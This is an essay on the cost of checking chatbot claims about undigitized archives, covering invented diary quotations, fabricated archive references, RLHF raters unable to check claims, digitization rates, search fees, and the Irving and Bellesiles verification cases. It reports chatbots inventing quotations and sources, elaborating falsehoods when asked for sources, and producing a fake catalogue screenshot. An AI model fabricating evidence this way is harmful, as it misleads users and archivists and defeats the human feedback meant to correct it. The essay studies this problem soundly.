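# Checking AI Claims Against Undigitized Archives: The Cost of Verification and the Quality of Feedback

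## Why can a claim be cheap to make and expensive to check?

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can generate a claim about the contents of an old letter, diary or government file within seconds. Many such documents exist only on paper or film, so a reader who doubts the claim may have to locate the document and go to see it. This difference in effort matters to historians. It also matters to the companies that build the models, because a standard training method relies on people to judge whether answers are good.

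In the spring of 2026, Jordan Sand, a historian of Japan at Georgetown University, asked three chatbots what a schoolgirl, "Setsuko S.", had said in her diary about the Battle of Saipan. *AI Is an Anti-Primary Source Machine* (Sand, 2026) describes the results. Setsuko was 16 when she wrote the entry in August 1944. She was living in the Japanese countryside, never visited the island, and knew of the battle from the newspapers. Her family printed the diary privately in 2019, and the text is not online. Sand teaches the entry in his own translation. Google's Gemini Pro described her as a typist for a company on Saipan and summarized experiences she never had. It also gave opening words for the diary, but Sand found with a quick search that they belong to an unidentified Japanese soldier. ChatGPT supplied several lines of direct quotation, all false. When Sand asked both for sources, they added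 to the story. The Chinese chatbot DeepSeek answered that it knew of no widely known public record of the diary, which was correct.

This was one informal test of three products with one question, and Sand hesitates to generalize from it. The diary is not in an archive, but a chatbot's user faces much the same problem as with an archival document, because the text needed to check the answer is not on the internet. Sand could see the errors at once because he had translated the diary. A student given the same answer would have had to learn that the 2019 printing existed, get a copy and read it in Japanese.

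### Two costs and their ratio

A claim's generation cost is the time, money and skill that go into producing it. Its verification cost is the time, money and skill needed to decide whether it is correct. The ratio of verification cost to generation cost, V/G, is below one when checking the claim is easier than producing it and above one when checking is harder. In a hypothetical case where a chatbot answers in ten seconds and the check takes an eight-hour day, the ratio is 2,880 to 1.

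People who work with computers often expect a ratio below one, meaning that an answer takes less work to check than to produce. Solving a sudoku takes a while because the solver has to try many candidates, but anyone can check a finished grid by reading its rows, columns and boxes. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives an extreme example. Confirming that two 1,000-digit primes multiply to a given number takes a split second, while recovering the primes from that number is practically impossible. When the ratio is that low, an unreliable generator does little harm because bad answers are easy to identify and discard.

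An archival claim is a statement about what an unpublished record says, or about whether such a record exists. These claims are harder to check than to make. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei, is mostly about tasks like sudoku, where checking an answer is easier than finding it, but it also lists some where checking is harder. Checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing the essay, and a person can quickly propose a new diet that would take years to test.

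Part of the reversal comes from what counts as producing a claim. Someone who fills a sudoku grid at random has not solved it, and a glance along the rows will show that. But a chatbot that invents a diary entry has still made a claim, and it reads as well as a true one. If the claim had to be right, the claimant would need to open the diary too, and making the claim would take about as much work as checking it, as Wei says is the case for adding two 900-digit numbers. The very high ratio of checking effort to production effort therefore applies to plausible claims made without looking at the record, which language models can produce with almost no effort.

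The ratio also depends on who is checking, as the difference between Sand and his students shows. Luberisse (2025), in *Verification Cost Asymmetry in Cognitive Warfare*, measures this kind of difference with a "verification cost asymmetry" coefficient, which divides one population's expected cost of checking a set of claims by another's cost of checking the same set. In his worked example, about forged versions of a government report, people without cryptographic tools need about 75 steps and people with them need three, a ratio of 25 to 1. The coefficient is easy to confuse with V/G, but it leaves out the work of making the claim. The tools also confirm only provenance, meaning that a document came unaltered from its stated source, and its contents may still be wrong.

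### Which tasks are easy to check?

Wei's main argument is about training. His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and he breaks verifiability into five conditions:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
3. A checker can handle many solutions at once.
4. The verdict tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
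5. A checker can rank many solutions to one problem from better to worse.

Archival claims meet the first condition fairly well, because a letter either contains a sentence or does not, although bad handwriting can make it hard to tell. But they are slow to check, and they can't be checked at scale when a specialist has to read the documents one by one. The verdict is reliable if the checker has seen the original, but much less so if they have relied on whether the answer sounds right. Wei notes that averaging many right-or-wrong verdicts can replace ranking, but then somebody has to pay for all of them.

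The law is a generalization from the history of AI benchmarks, and Wei does not measure the proportion. He also notes that benchmarks that fail the first four conditions would struggle to become popular. This weakens the evidence somewhat, since the successes were on tasks that people picked partly for being checkable.

He is more convincing when he says that people can make checking easier by doing work in advance. An answer key, for example, makes a competition problem trivial to mark. The closest equivalent for an archive is a searchable transcription, which someone has to make page by page before any check becomes easier.

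AI alignment researcher John Wentworth goes further in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, arguing that checking can be harder than generating. He traces the belief that checking is easier to the computer science question of whether P equals NP. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can verify quickly, and the usual conjecture is that some of these problems are still hard to solve. Wentworth objects that the conjecture covers only problems whose solutions are easy to check. Outside NP, for example, it is easy to write a program that stops running, but no general procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will stop.

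Commenters on the post raise some good objections. One says that a customer can send back a program whose behavior is obscure and ask for one that obviously stops. Another points out that the programmer in the example never supplied a proof, whereas verifying normally means checking a claim together with its support. There is also everyday evidence that checking can be easier, since reviewing a paper is less work than writing one. A reply in the thread counters that reviewing is easy only because nobody expects a reviewer to catch every mistake. Checking gets hard when a statement has to hold for all cases, or when somebody is trying to fool the checker.

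Much of this dispute goes away once the archival claim is specific. A checker can settle the claim that a letter in box 12, folder 3 bears a certain date by looking in the folder. If the claim is only that some letter in a ministry's files bears the date, finding the letter confirms it, but refuting it requires reading all the files. The reverse is true of the claim that no letter in the files bears the date, since a single letter refutes it. Claims about invented documents usually don't give a location, and they are the worst case because there is nothing to find and no clear point at which to stop searching. Asking the AI for a box number helps only if the number it gives is real, and when Sand asked for sources, the AI invented more.

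### Truths in the text and truths in the world

In *LLM verification*, the economist Tom Cunningham (2025) distinguishes internal from external properties of a text by their ground truth, the fact or document that settles whether a claim is correct. The distinction explains why invented answers are so hard to spot by reading. An internal property is easy to check because its ground truth is human judgment. A person can tell whether a joke is funny by hearing it, for example. Reading the text more closely does not help with an external property, because its ground truth lies in the world. A reader can judge whether Setsuko's supposed diary is moving, but needs evidence from outside the text to establish where she was in the summer of 1944.

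Cunningham also sketches a small model of how readers' judgment changes when good writing becomes easy to produce. The reader cares about quality, q, but observes only a signal, s = q + p, where p is polish. As long as good work tends to be polished, s is a reliable guide to q. Once language models give everybody a high p, s is less useful for telling good work from bad, and readers rely more on other things, such as the author's reputation. An exact quotation from an unpublished diary used to be a useful signal, because a writer who had one had probably seen the diary. ChatGPT's false quotations look the same but are not evidence that the writer has seen it.

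He nevertheless expects machine checking to bring large benefits in fields where checking now takes a lot of work, and he imagines documents that come with a list of properties, such as factual accuracy, that several language models have verified. That may well work where the evidence is online. But neither he nor Wei nor Wentworth discusses archives. If the evidence exists only on paper in an archive, the checking model has no more access to it than the model that wrote the answer.

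### From paper to searchable text

The Society of American Archivists defines archives as records created or received by a person, family or organization and preserved for their continuing value. The word also means the institution that keeps them. A record may be a letter, a ledger, a map or a reel of film. Researchers navigate a collection with a finding aid, a description that, according to the Society's entry *finding aid*, often covers the collection's history and arrangement and lists its series and folders.

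Finding aids usually don't describe individual documents. The US National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) describes its holdings in levels. A record group most often holds the records of federal agencies, a series holds records that arose from the same activity, a file unit might be a folder of memos, and an item might be one memo. According to NARA's *The National Archives Catalog*, over 95% of NARA's holdings are described at the series level, which is much less detailed than an entry for every memo.

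Suppose a chatbot says that a clerk appears in a 1931 memo. If archivists have only catalogued the series that holds the memo, a checker can find out where the series is, but probably not whether it mentions the clerk, since most descriptions in NARA's catalogue leave out the names of individuals. If someone has put a photograph of the memo online, the checker doesn't have to travel to the archive, but the image isn't searchable text. The National Archives' *What can I use Discovery for?*, a guide to the catalogue of the UK government's archive, warns that the search covers titles and descriptions but not the words inside digitised records. A search for the clerk would find nothing, even though the memo is on the website.

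A person or character-recognition software transcribes the picture into text, which becomes searchable when the archive adds it to an index. NARA indexes both machine-read text and volunteers' transcriptions, and cautions that machine-read text, especially from handwriting, is "far from perfect". So even a full-text search can miss a name that is on the page.

Most records have never been photographed. Readers can see around 7% of the records of The National Archives in Britain online. NARA's catalogue holds hundreds of millions of images, but they cover only a small percentage of the agency's records. A record is undigitized if no image or text of it is available by computer. According to The National Archives, checking one of its undigitized records means visiting the reading rooms in London, paying for a search or ordering copies.

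A model can still sometimes help with such records. In *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery* (2026), the historian Mark Humphries describes asking OpenAI's newest model who made an anonymous 1808 sketchbook that Yale University has put online. In 22 minutes the model named a candidate and pointed to a source in a paper archive that it predicted would prove the case. Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra identifies author of 1808 album in 22 minutes* (2026) reports that the candidate was a French aristocrat, the Viscount of Chabot, and the source was his travel diary, preserved on microfilm, which the model had traced through a footnote in a doctoral thesis. Humphries ordered copies and found an entry in which Chabot records sketching Fort St. Joseph from the same viewpoint as a page of the sketchbook. A competing model, Fable 5.2, also correctly named Chabot but did not find the diary that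 let Humphries check the claim.

Humphries (2026) reports in *The Implications of Fast History* that the curator Abe Zettek and his colleague Shawn Patterson had already identified Chabot two years earlier for a museum exhibit but had not published the finding. This too is a single case, and it differs from Sand's in the model and the kind of task. The Chabot case also had a published footnote leading to the diary, so the two cases cannot show how often models get such things right.

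### Where human feedback comes in

Developers train chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The chatbot writes two or more answers to the same question, and a rater, usually a person but sometimes another model, marks the better one. The developers use many of these comparisons to train a separate reward model, which predicts how good an answer will seem to raters. They then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher with the reward model. The truth of an answer affects this process only as far as the raters know it, so it remains unclear how a claim they haven't checked affects the reward.

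Oversight means judging a model's output well enough to correct it or train on the verdict. Raters do this during training, and editors or archivists may do it once an answer is in circulation. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike bases his approach to harder tasks on the principle that evaluation is easier than generation. His example is a large program full of subtle bugs. A person would struggle to find them, but if another model points to a possible bug, the person can judge fairly easily whether it is one.

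That person has the code to look at. A rater who received the three answers to Sand's question would see a mention of a typist on Saipan, some quotations and an admission of ignorance, but wouldn't have the diary to check them against. If another model warned that the quotations looked invented, the rater couldn't check that warning either.

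## How much work does it take to check one archival claim?

To check an archival claim properly, for example that a certain clerk appears in a 1931 ministry memo, a rater has to work out what the reference means, find the institution that holds the record, get access to it, locate the memo, read it, and decide whether it supports the claim. Published timings for a complete check are rare. The best evidence of how much work a check takes comes from what archives charge for searches and from a few cases in which experts went through another historian's sources.

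### From a reference to a verdict

Resolving a reference means turning it into something an archivist could fetch, and sometimes this takes minutes. Who Do You Think You Are? Magazine's *My ‘methodology’ was a series of errors* describes how Lyn James, a family historian, asked Google's Gemini about the Beatons of Dorset. Gemini cited a will left by a Francis Beaton in 1652 and gave four different reference numbers for it. She looked them up in the online catalogue of The National Archives in Britain, and all four belonged to other men's wills. When she asked for a picture of the search result, Gemini generated a fake screenshot with the word "Archives" misspelled. A later response described the numbers as guesses. That explanation is weak evidence because it came from the same model that made up the references, but the catalogue entries show that the numbers were wrong.

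James could do this from home because the catalogue lists these wills under the names of the people who made them, and the National Archives has put its wills from 1384 to 1858 online. But her four searches ruled out only four numbers. To conclude that Francis left no will in that court, she also had to trust that the catalogue was complete.

A vaguer reference may not identify the right institution. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) runs a large historical archive and now receives references that chatbots have made up. Its *Important notice* on the problem says that a reference can also fail because the citation is incomplete or another institution has the document. It tells users they may have to look into the reference's administrative history (roughly, which office created the files and what happened to them afterwards). An archivist who knows the collection may remember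 this, but most other people would have to ask one.

Access depends mainly on money, travel and permission. Reading records in person at The National Archives is free, but the reader has to get to Kew, in west London. Some records are closed to the public. Library and Archives Canada restricts the service files of Canadians who survived the Second World War, and anyone who wants to see one must file a formal information request.

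The checker then has to find the memo, which can be hard if the archive hasn't described its individual files. Library and Archives Canada's *Evaluation of Public Services* reports that only 24.4% of the institution's government records have a description of the individual file or item, compared with about 53% of its private archives. For all textual records, the share is close to 30%. The institution estimates that it still has to write about 14 million of these descriptions for government records alone. Without them, researchers often have to ask the staff for help or travel to the archive and look for themselves. These percentages come from performance data, though most of the evaluation rests on internal documents and interviews with employees.

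At this stage, a finding aid mostly helps people who have used one before. The same evaluation describes the hierarchical layout and specialized language of finding aids as a significant barrier for casual users. Someone looking for the clerk would have to guess which branch of the ministry dealt with him and which series holds that branch's memos.

Reading the document may take skills that few people have. Richard Evans, a historian of modern Germany, says very few Germans can now read the handwriting used there until after the Second World War. Handwriting-recognition software can do some of this work, but only after someone has photographed the page.

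The last step is to judge what the words prove. A memo might name a different clerk with the same surname, or it might be a draft of a decision the ministry never took. A careful amateur can search a catalogue, order copies and look through files, but tracing a vague reference usually requires an archivist. Old handwriting, a foreign language or a disputed meaning requires someone who knows the period.

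### How much is online?

Most claims about records can't be checked remotely, because most records aren't online. According to NARA's *Record Group Explorer*, the US National Archives had 462 million scans online in April 2026, or 3.78% of its estimated 12.2 billion pages of textual records. That percentage can't be relied on to two decimal places, because NARA estimates the page total by multiplying the volume of the records in cubic feet by an average of 2,500 pages per cubic foot. NARA's *About the National Archives* gives slightly different totals for the same month, 500 million digitized pages and 13.5 billion pieces of paper, but the share is about the same.

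This won't change quickly. NARA's *FY 2027 Annual Performance Plan* sets targets that rise from 500 million pages online in 2026 to 750 million in 2030, about 6% of the current estimate of total pages. At that pace, scanning the rest would take almost two centuries, even if the archive took in no more paper.

Britain's National Archives says on one web page that over 5% of its records are online, and on another that around 7% are. In Canada the share was about 2.5 to 3% in 2020, according to an interview with the national archivist, Leslie Weir, quoted in Anglo-Celtic Connections' *In charge of the world's third largest national library* (2020). Weir explained that the percentage hardly changed because new paper kept arriving.

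The Canadian figure is old, and Library and Archives Canada has since sped up its scanning, from 2.2 million images in 2020–2021 to 10 million in 2024–2025. But it expected to put only about 500,000 of those 10 million on its own website and another 2.5 million on the site of a partner, Internet Archive Canada. Copyright, privacy law and missing descriptions keep most of the other scans offline, where they are no more useful to an outside checker than the paper originals.

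These percentages probably understate how often a claim can be checked online, because archives tend to digitize the records that most people want. The National Archives has put many of its most popular records online, including wills, and commercial partners have put censuses and First World War soldiers' papers online. A claim about an ancestor's will is therefore much more likely to be checkable online than one about a ministry's internal memos.

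### What does a search cost?

People who can't visit an archive can often pay someone to search it for them. The National Archives' *Our fees* lists searches at £38.95 per 15 minutes, or £155.80 an hour. A page check, in which staff count the pages and quote a price for copying, costs another £9.92, and most digital copies cost £1.52 a page. If staff found the 1931 memo within 15 minutes, in a ten-page file, the customer would pay £64.07 to see the file. The archive charges for search time, so the customer would still pay the search fee if it turned out not to hold the record.

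Local archives are cheaper. South West Heritage Trust's *Charges from January 2026* lists private research at £44 an hour, with a minimum of £22. The Museum of Croydon offers up to 30 minutes of free research and refers anyone who needs more to an independent researcher, according to its *Fees and Charges*. Its staff may search closed records for £45 an hour, but only when someone has a legitimate need that can't reasonably be met another way.

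The National Archives sets its fees to recover its costs, so they are a reasonable guide to how much work a search takes. The fees cover finding and copying a document, but the customer still has to read and interpret it. Before it raised its prices in February 2026, The National Archives promised to answer a paid search within 20 working days of payment. A company that wanted to use the answer as training feedback could also have to wait about a month for it.

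### Why is it harder to prove that a document doesn't exist?

Searching for a document takes longer, on average, if it doesn't exist. Suppose a catalogue narrows a letter's location to 40 boxes but doesn't list their contents, and a reader needs 30 minutes to check each box. If the letter exists and is equally likely to be in any of them, the reader will check an average of (1 + 40) / 2 = 20.5 boxes, which takes 10.25 hours. If it doesn't exist, the reader has to check all 40, which takes 20 hours.

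The reader doesn't know in advance which of these searches will be needed. If *p* is the probability that the letter exists, the expected time is 10.25*p* + 20(1 − *p*) hours. That is 11.2 hours per claim for a source whose letters exist nine times out of ten, and 19 hours for a source that invents nine out of ten. Checking a claim therefore takes longer, on average, when the source is unreliable.

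Stopping the search early saves time but leaves considerable doubt about whether the letter exists. The table below assumes a 50% chance, before the search, that the letter exists, and a reader who never overlooks it.

| Boxes searched without finding it | Hours spent | Remaining chance that the letter exists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 5 | 43% |
| 20 | 10 | 33% |
| 30 | 15 | 20% |
| 40 | 20 | 0% |

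Ten hours of unsuccessful searching, about as long as it takes on average to find a real letter, only lowers the probability that the letter exists from a half to a third. The zero in the last row is too low. If the reader would miss the letter one time in ten even with the right box open, there is still a 9% chance that it exists after an unsuccessful search of all 40 boxes. It might also be in a different series or another archive.

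A successful search is also easier for others to check. Someone who finds the letter can photograph it, and anyone who can read it can then confirm the find in a few minutes. After a failed search, the searcher can only report having looked, and anyone who doubts the report would have to go through the boxes again.

At the prices above, the full search would cost £3,116 at The National Archives or £880 at the South West Heritage Trust, if either would take it on. Many archives wouldn't take on a search like this. For instance, The London Archives' Paid Document Research Service only offers fairly short searches of documents the customer has already chosen from the catalogue, and it doesn't guarantee a result.

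Confirming that a record is absent can be cheap when a good index exists. The National Archives' *Record-copying fees* lists a "Letter of No Evidence of Naturalisation" at £27.15, less than half the £68.84 fee for a certified copy of a naturalization certificate. Presumably staff can look up the person's name in an index without reading through files. As its title indicates, the letter states only that the archive found no evidence, which is a weaker claim than that the person never became a citizen.

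### Requests for records that never existed

Archives have begun to complain that chatbots send people looking for imaginary records. In a notice that the press reported in December 2025, the ICRC says that ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and other chatbots may invent catalogue numbers, document descriptions and even whole platforms. Vergano's *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals* names two of these inventions, the *Journal of International Relief* and the International Humanitarian Digital Repository.

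The ICRC also said that a missing reference doesn't mean it is withholding information. A user who trusts the chatbot may take a failed search as a sign of secrecy, and the archive can't produce a document to show otherwise.

The notice overstates the problem when it says that generative AI tools always produce an answer and can't indicate that no information exists. When Sand asked DeepSeek about Setsuko's diary, it more or less indicated that no information existed. The ICRC's claim that chatbots often fill a gap with something plausible is better supported, although the ICRC doesn't say how many such requests it has received.

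The one widely quoted number comes from the Library of Virginia. Sarah Falls, who heads its work with researchers, told Vergano that the library estimates ChatGPT now generates 15% of the reference questions it receives by email. There is no published count behind this estimate. It also isn't the share of questions that contain a false reference, since Falls said only that some of the ChatGPT questions do. Paul's *Librarians can’t keep up with bad AI* repeats the figure from Vergano's article and doesn't add a second measurement.

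Some of the invented citations are to published works and others are to unique documents. Falls said her staff find it "much harder to prove that a unique record doesn’t exist". Published works appear in library catalogues and journal indexes, so a fake one is easier to rule out, but a real letter may not be listed anywhere.

The library plans to ask researchers to vet their sources before they write in and to disclose when a source came from AI. It will probably also tell them that it must limit the time it spends verifying information. That limit is understandable, but staff will sometimes have to stop searching before they know whether a record exists.

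### Checking David Irving

Two well-documented checks show what the work involves when experts do it thoroughly. Both concern books that people wrote before the time of chatbots, so they help show how much work checking takes but not how often AI makes things up.

In 1996 the British writer David Irving sued the American historian Deborah Lipstadt and her publisher, Penguin, for libel. Lipstadt had written that he was a Holocaust denier who falsified evidence. English law required the defense to prove that this was true, so the defense lawyers engaged Evans to examine Irving's work. *The Holocaust in Court* (Evans 2003) describes how he did it.

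Evans started in January 1998 and had until July 1999. Two of his PhD students worked on the case for a year or more. They collected the many editions of Irving's thirty or so books and visited or wrote to archives in Moscow, Berlin, Munich, Washington and elsewhere. Evans told the court that one of his researchers had found three Foreign Office documents in Britain's Public Record Office, according to the trial transcript published by Holocaust Denial on Trial.

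The team also had material that an ordinary reviewer never gets, because court orders forced Irving to hand over his research notes, private diaries, correspondence and more than 250 recordings of his speeches. This let them compare some passages with Irving's own transcripts and photocopies of the documents without a trip to the archive.

Even with three people and 18 months, they couldn't check everything, so Evans concentrated on a couple of dozen documents, or bundles of documents, that Irving had presented as the only reliable evidence of Hitler's attitude to the persecution of the Jews. As a control, he added Irving's account of the Allied bombing of Dresden to see whether the problems went beyond the subject of Hitler. The time spent per claim is hard to estimate because the same months also went on tasks such as transcribing speeches.

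One of the documents was a note that Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, made of a telephone call on 30 November 1941. It mentions a transport of Jews from Berlin and adds "keine Vernichtung", meaning "no annihilation". In *Hitler's War* (1977), Irving presented this as an order from Hitler that no Jews anywhere should be exterminated. But the note is about a single trainload and doesn't mention Hitler. Himmler's appointment diary, which turned up in a Moscow archive in the 1990s, shows that he met Hitler only after making the call. A checker could refute the word "anywhere" by reading the note correctly, but needed a second document, in another country, to show that the order very probably didn't come from Hitler.

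Some of the changes were tiny. A judge at the Nuremberg trials wrote "this I doubt" in brackets after one detail of a witness's testimony about Auschwitz. Irving dropped the brackets and added the word "all", so the judge seemed to doubt the witness's entire testimony. Nobody could have caught this without seeing the judge's notes.

Irving printed a police report that put the dead at Dresden at 202,040. He had seen only a copy several steps removed from the original, which was later found and gave the figure as 20,204. Evans concludes that somebody in the Nazi propaganda ministry had added a zero. In this case a reader could have suspected the number without going to an archive. Dresden had about 600,000 inhabitants, so a third of them would have had to die, compared with 3.3% in the devastating raid on Hamburg in 1943.

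The final report ran to 740 pages and contained dozens of examples. Evans argued that Irving's mistakes must have been deliberate because they all served to excuse Hitler or make the Allies look worse, whereas a careless historian's mistakes would not consistently favor one side. The judge agreed. In his judgment of April 2000, quoted in Irving Trial Archive's *Irving v Penguin Books & Lipstadt*, he found that Irving had "persistently and deliberately misrepresented and manipulated historical evidence".

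Reviewers hadn't seen the distortions in Irving's books earlier because his elaborate footnotes to original documents gave the impression that the evidence supported him. The footnotes generally led to real documents, so a reviewer who only confirmed that the sources existed would have been reassured. Finding the distortions required reading the documents next to the text, which took German, sometimes a knowledge of the old handwriting, and a good deal of time. Irving was also known for getting diaries and letters from the families of former Nazis, which a reviewer couldn't simply order in a reading room. At the trial, most of the journalists couldn't follow the arguments about documents, and the judge later admitted that he had found them taxing.

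### Checking *Arming America*

The second case concerns statistics in *Arming America* (2000), in which Michael Bellesiles, a historian at Emory University, argued that guns were uncommon in America until the approach of the Civil War. Much of his evidence came from probate records, which include inventories of what people owned when they died. He reported that a surprisingly low percentage of these inventories listed guns.

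Critics checked different parts of the book, depending on their knowledge and which records they could reach. At least at first, nobody commissioned a single investigation like Evans's. Clayton Cramer, one of the earliest critics, was then a graduate student in California. According to the history blog Boston 1775 (2020), he lacked the resources to repeat most of the probate research, which was in the east, and looked for errors elsewhere in the book. James Lindgren, a law professor at Northwestern University, was better placed to check the probate research because he and his team had already worked in some of the same archives. Other scholars checked the homicide figures and the militia records.

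*Fall from Grace* (Lindgren, 2002) gives the timeline. Bellesiles first published his thesis in the *Journal of American History* in 1996. His book, *Arming America*, came out in September 2000, and by January 2001 critics had found an extraordinary number of errors and were discussing them on scholarly email lists. Columbia University still gave it the Bancroft Prize, a leading history award, that April. Academic journals began publishing the most damaging critiques only about a year after the book's release. *Bellesiles's Arming America Redux* (Cramer, 2017) dates the report of Emory's investigative committee to July 2002, and Columbia withdrew the prize the same year. Critics found the first serious errors within about four months of the book's release, but the official response took about two years.

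Some errors were much harder to detect than others. Bellesiles cited San Francisco probate records for the 1850s, but a journalist learned from a reference librarian in the city that the 1906 earthquake and fire had destroyed all the official ones (Washington Times, 2002). It is rare for one fact to rule out a whole set of records. Even so, Lindgren went to Contra Costa County, across the bay, and he thanks five people who located and examined documents there.

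Other checks required going back to the inventories. Lindgren found that Bellesiles had counted guns in about 100 colonial Rhode Island wills that didn't exist, because the people had died without making one. In the abstract of a later version of his review, Lindgren (2005) puts the error rate for guns in Vermont estates at over 60%.

But some of the false claims rested on sources that any good library could supply. Bellesiles wrote that the courts of Plymouth Colony had heard five cases of assault and no homicides in 46 years. The records he cited are published and well indexed. According to an article on History News Network, the historian Randolph Roth went through them and found eleven murder cases over a slightly longer period, and four more deaths that may have been murders. Lindgren counted more than 60 assaults in the same records.

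One error was visible in the published figures. Bellesiles reported that 14.7% of inventories from 1765 to 1790 listed guns. Only the frontier region was below that average, and it had just 1,200 cases. The average could stay that low only if the other regions contributed very few cases. Lindgren calculated that the sixteen Southern counties could have supplied no more than about 200 in total over the 26 years, fewer than a single large Southern county would have had in a few years. Bellesiles didn't state how many cases he had from each region, and the journal didn't insist that he do so. If he had, anyone familiar with probate records could have seen that the numbers were impossible.

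That omission is one reason the problems got through peer review. After the 1996 article appeared, a group of historians, many of them specialists in quantitative work, discussed how it could have passed and concluded that the journal had probably not asked any of them to review it. The article won the journal's prize for the best article of the year. In Lindgren's account, the people who knew most about early American guns or about statistics were the most skeptical, and those who knew less were the most enthusiastic. Lindgren was a leading critic, not a neutral witness, but the arithmetic can be checked without relying on his account.

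Politics also hindered the checking. The first critics were mostly gun-rights activists and writers without university posts, and many historians attributed their attacks to ideology. Lindgren was harder to dismiss because he disliked guns and had previously written in favor of gun control. Looking back on the affair in Christianity Today (2002), one reviewer admitted that he had deliberately left the probate records out of his review because he wasn't sure how compelling they were. He called this an "abject failure" to think through the evidence. His favorable review embarrassed him, although he had never endorsed the part of the book that turned out to be worst.

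Lindgren and the others also lacked the kind of help that the court gave Evans. Bellesiles had described the probate records as "primarily on microfilm in the federal archives" in an email that Lindgren later published and that Bellesiles said he didn't recognize. A checker couldn't tell from that description which reel to order. Bellesiles's notes might have identified the reel, but according to another article on History News Network, he said that a flood in Emory's history building had destroyed the notes. Anyone who wanted to know how he had arrived at his percentages had to go back to the county records and count again.

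## What happens on Wikipedia when sources are hard to reach?

Bellesiles's critics spent about two years on one book. Wikipedia has millions of articles, and most of the people who check them are volunteers who choose what to work on. They have written rules for claims whose sources are hard to reach, and researchers have measured some of what happens under those rules. Nearly all of this evidence concerns books, journals and websites, so it is useful as a comparison for archival claims but doesn't test them directly.

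### What does an editor have to prove?

Under Wikipedia's verifiability policy, as of April 2024, readers must be able to check that the information in an article comes from a reliable, published source. Editors must cite a source for every quotation and for anything that somebody has challenged or is likely to challenge. The source must "directly support" the claim, meaning that it states the information explicitly. An editor who is certain of a fact but has no source for it must leave it out.

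The burden of proof lies with whoever adds a claim, or restores one that another editor has removed. An editor can meet it just by citing a source that they believe in good faith to be sufficient. After that, anyone who wants to remove the claim has to name a specific problem, such as that the source doesn't support it. To know that, they have to read the source, so challenging a claim may take much more work than adding a citation for it.

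Wikipedia's policy forbids editors to reject a reliable source because it is costly or difficult to get, and notes that some rare historical sources may be available only in museum collections and archives. Wikipedia's offline sources page explains that articles would lean towards the internet era if editors accepted only what they could open in a browser. The page also criticizes some editors for deleting material from print books because they couldn't confirm it online.

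Editors who can't reach a source can get help. According to Wikipedia's help page *Find sources*, anyone can ask other editors for a particular source, and those who have made at least 500 edits over six months can apply to use subscription databases. The Wikimedia Foundation, which operates Wikipedia, is also piloting a scheme to buy sources that editors request. More than 100 publishers have given editors free access to their articles, according to the University of Jyväskylä's *Impact and reliable knowledge through Wikipedia*. This help makes published work much easier to check, but it does little for editors who need to check unpublished documents, such as memos kept in an archive's reading room.

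When two editors disagree about what a source contains, Wikipedia's policy is that the one who has it should, as a courtesy, quote the relevant passage to the other. This applies only to disputes, so a claim that nobody objects to can stay in an article for years without anyone except its author having seen the source. An editor commenting in The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's community newspaper, wrote "verifiable≠verified" to distinguish claims that can be checked from claims that someone has checked.

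### Can editors cite archival documents?

The policy rules out unpublished sources, but it defines "published" broadly, as made available to the public in some form. A footnote extends this to documents in publicly accessible archives and inscriptions on tombstones. By this definition, a memo that any visitor to Kew can order is published, even if only one copy exists.

Editors took a stricter view when they voted 41 to 19 against Wikipedia's archival sources proposal (2006). The proposal arose from an article about the Hopkins School, in which the main author had used the school's archive for the history of its mascot. It would have let editors cite unpublished archival material if no published source existed, the information was uncontroversial, and the archive was open to the public or answered requests. The citation would also have had to link to a website showing that the archive existed.

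Much of the argument was about who could check such a citation. Supporters pointed out that Wikipedia already accepted out-of-print books that hardly anyone could find, and that an archival document at least has a known location. One opponent replied that libraries lend books to each other, so even a rare book is far easier to get than a document held in one place. Another, who used archives for their own research, expected "endless invocations of material only one editor has seen".

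A third opponent wrote that ordering a document from a large state archive can be easier than tracking down an obscure book, given the exact catalogue number and a credit card. But they worried that too few editors had the time and expertise to verify such a source, and that amateurs often misinterpret archival material. In the cases of Irving and *Arming America*, too, getting hold of the documents was only part of the work.

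According to the failed proposal's page, the consensus was that archival sources are unpublished and therefore unusable. This is hard to reconcile with the later footnote, but only the footnote is part of the policy, so a document in a public archive is allowed in principle. Other rules limit its use. Articles should rest largely on secondary sources, such as works by historians, and editors may not combine sources to reach a new conclusion. An editor could cite Himmler's note of his telephone call for the words it contains. But to use the note and Himmler's appointment diary together as evidence that the order probably didn't come from Hitler, the editor would have to cite a historian, such as Evans, who had already drawn that conclusion from them.

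Wikipedia thus leaves most archival checking to the authors whose books it cites. That is sensible for an encyclopedia written by volunteers, but an article that correctly cites Irving's *Hitler's War* would pass a citation check and still repeat his error. Editors would have to catch it by questioning whether the book is a reliable source.

### How often do readers open a source?

Piccardi, Redi and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia*, recorded what readers of the English Wikipedia did with references over four weeks in the spring of 2019. Readers clicked on a reference in 0.29% of views of pages that had at least one linked reference. The rate was 0.56% on desktop and 0.13% on mobile. The articles cited 24 million different web addresses, 93% of which got no clicks during the four weeks.

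Even these clicks weren't all attempts to check a claim. Readers clicked references more often in short articles and in low-quality ones, and Piccardi and colleagues think this suggests that people mostly turn to references when the article lacks the information they want. On desktop computers, readers most often hovered over a footnote number until the reference popped up. This shows them that the claim has a source, but not whether the source supports it, and Irving's footnotes reassured his reviewers in much the same way.

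The study can't show how often editors check sources, because the researchers deliberately excluded everyone who was logged in or made an anonymous edit during the period. They also excluded automated accounts. An editor might have checked all of an article's references even if no reader clicked on any of them. The data also omit any check made without a click. About 20% of references had no link to their source, and the logs wouldn't record someone looking one of them up in a library.

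The clicks do show that Wikipedia can't count on its readers to find mistakes in its citations. A popular article has so many readers that it may still get enough clicks for somebody to notice a problem, but the chance is much smaller for an obscure article with a paper source.

### How many claims match their sources?

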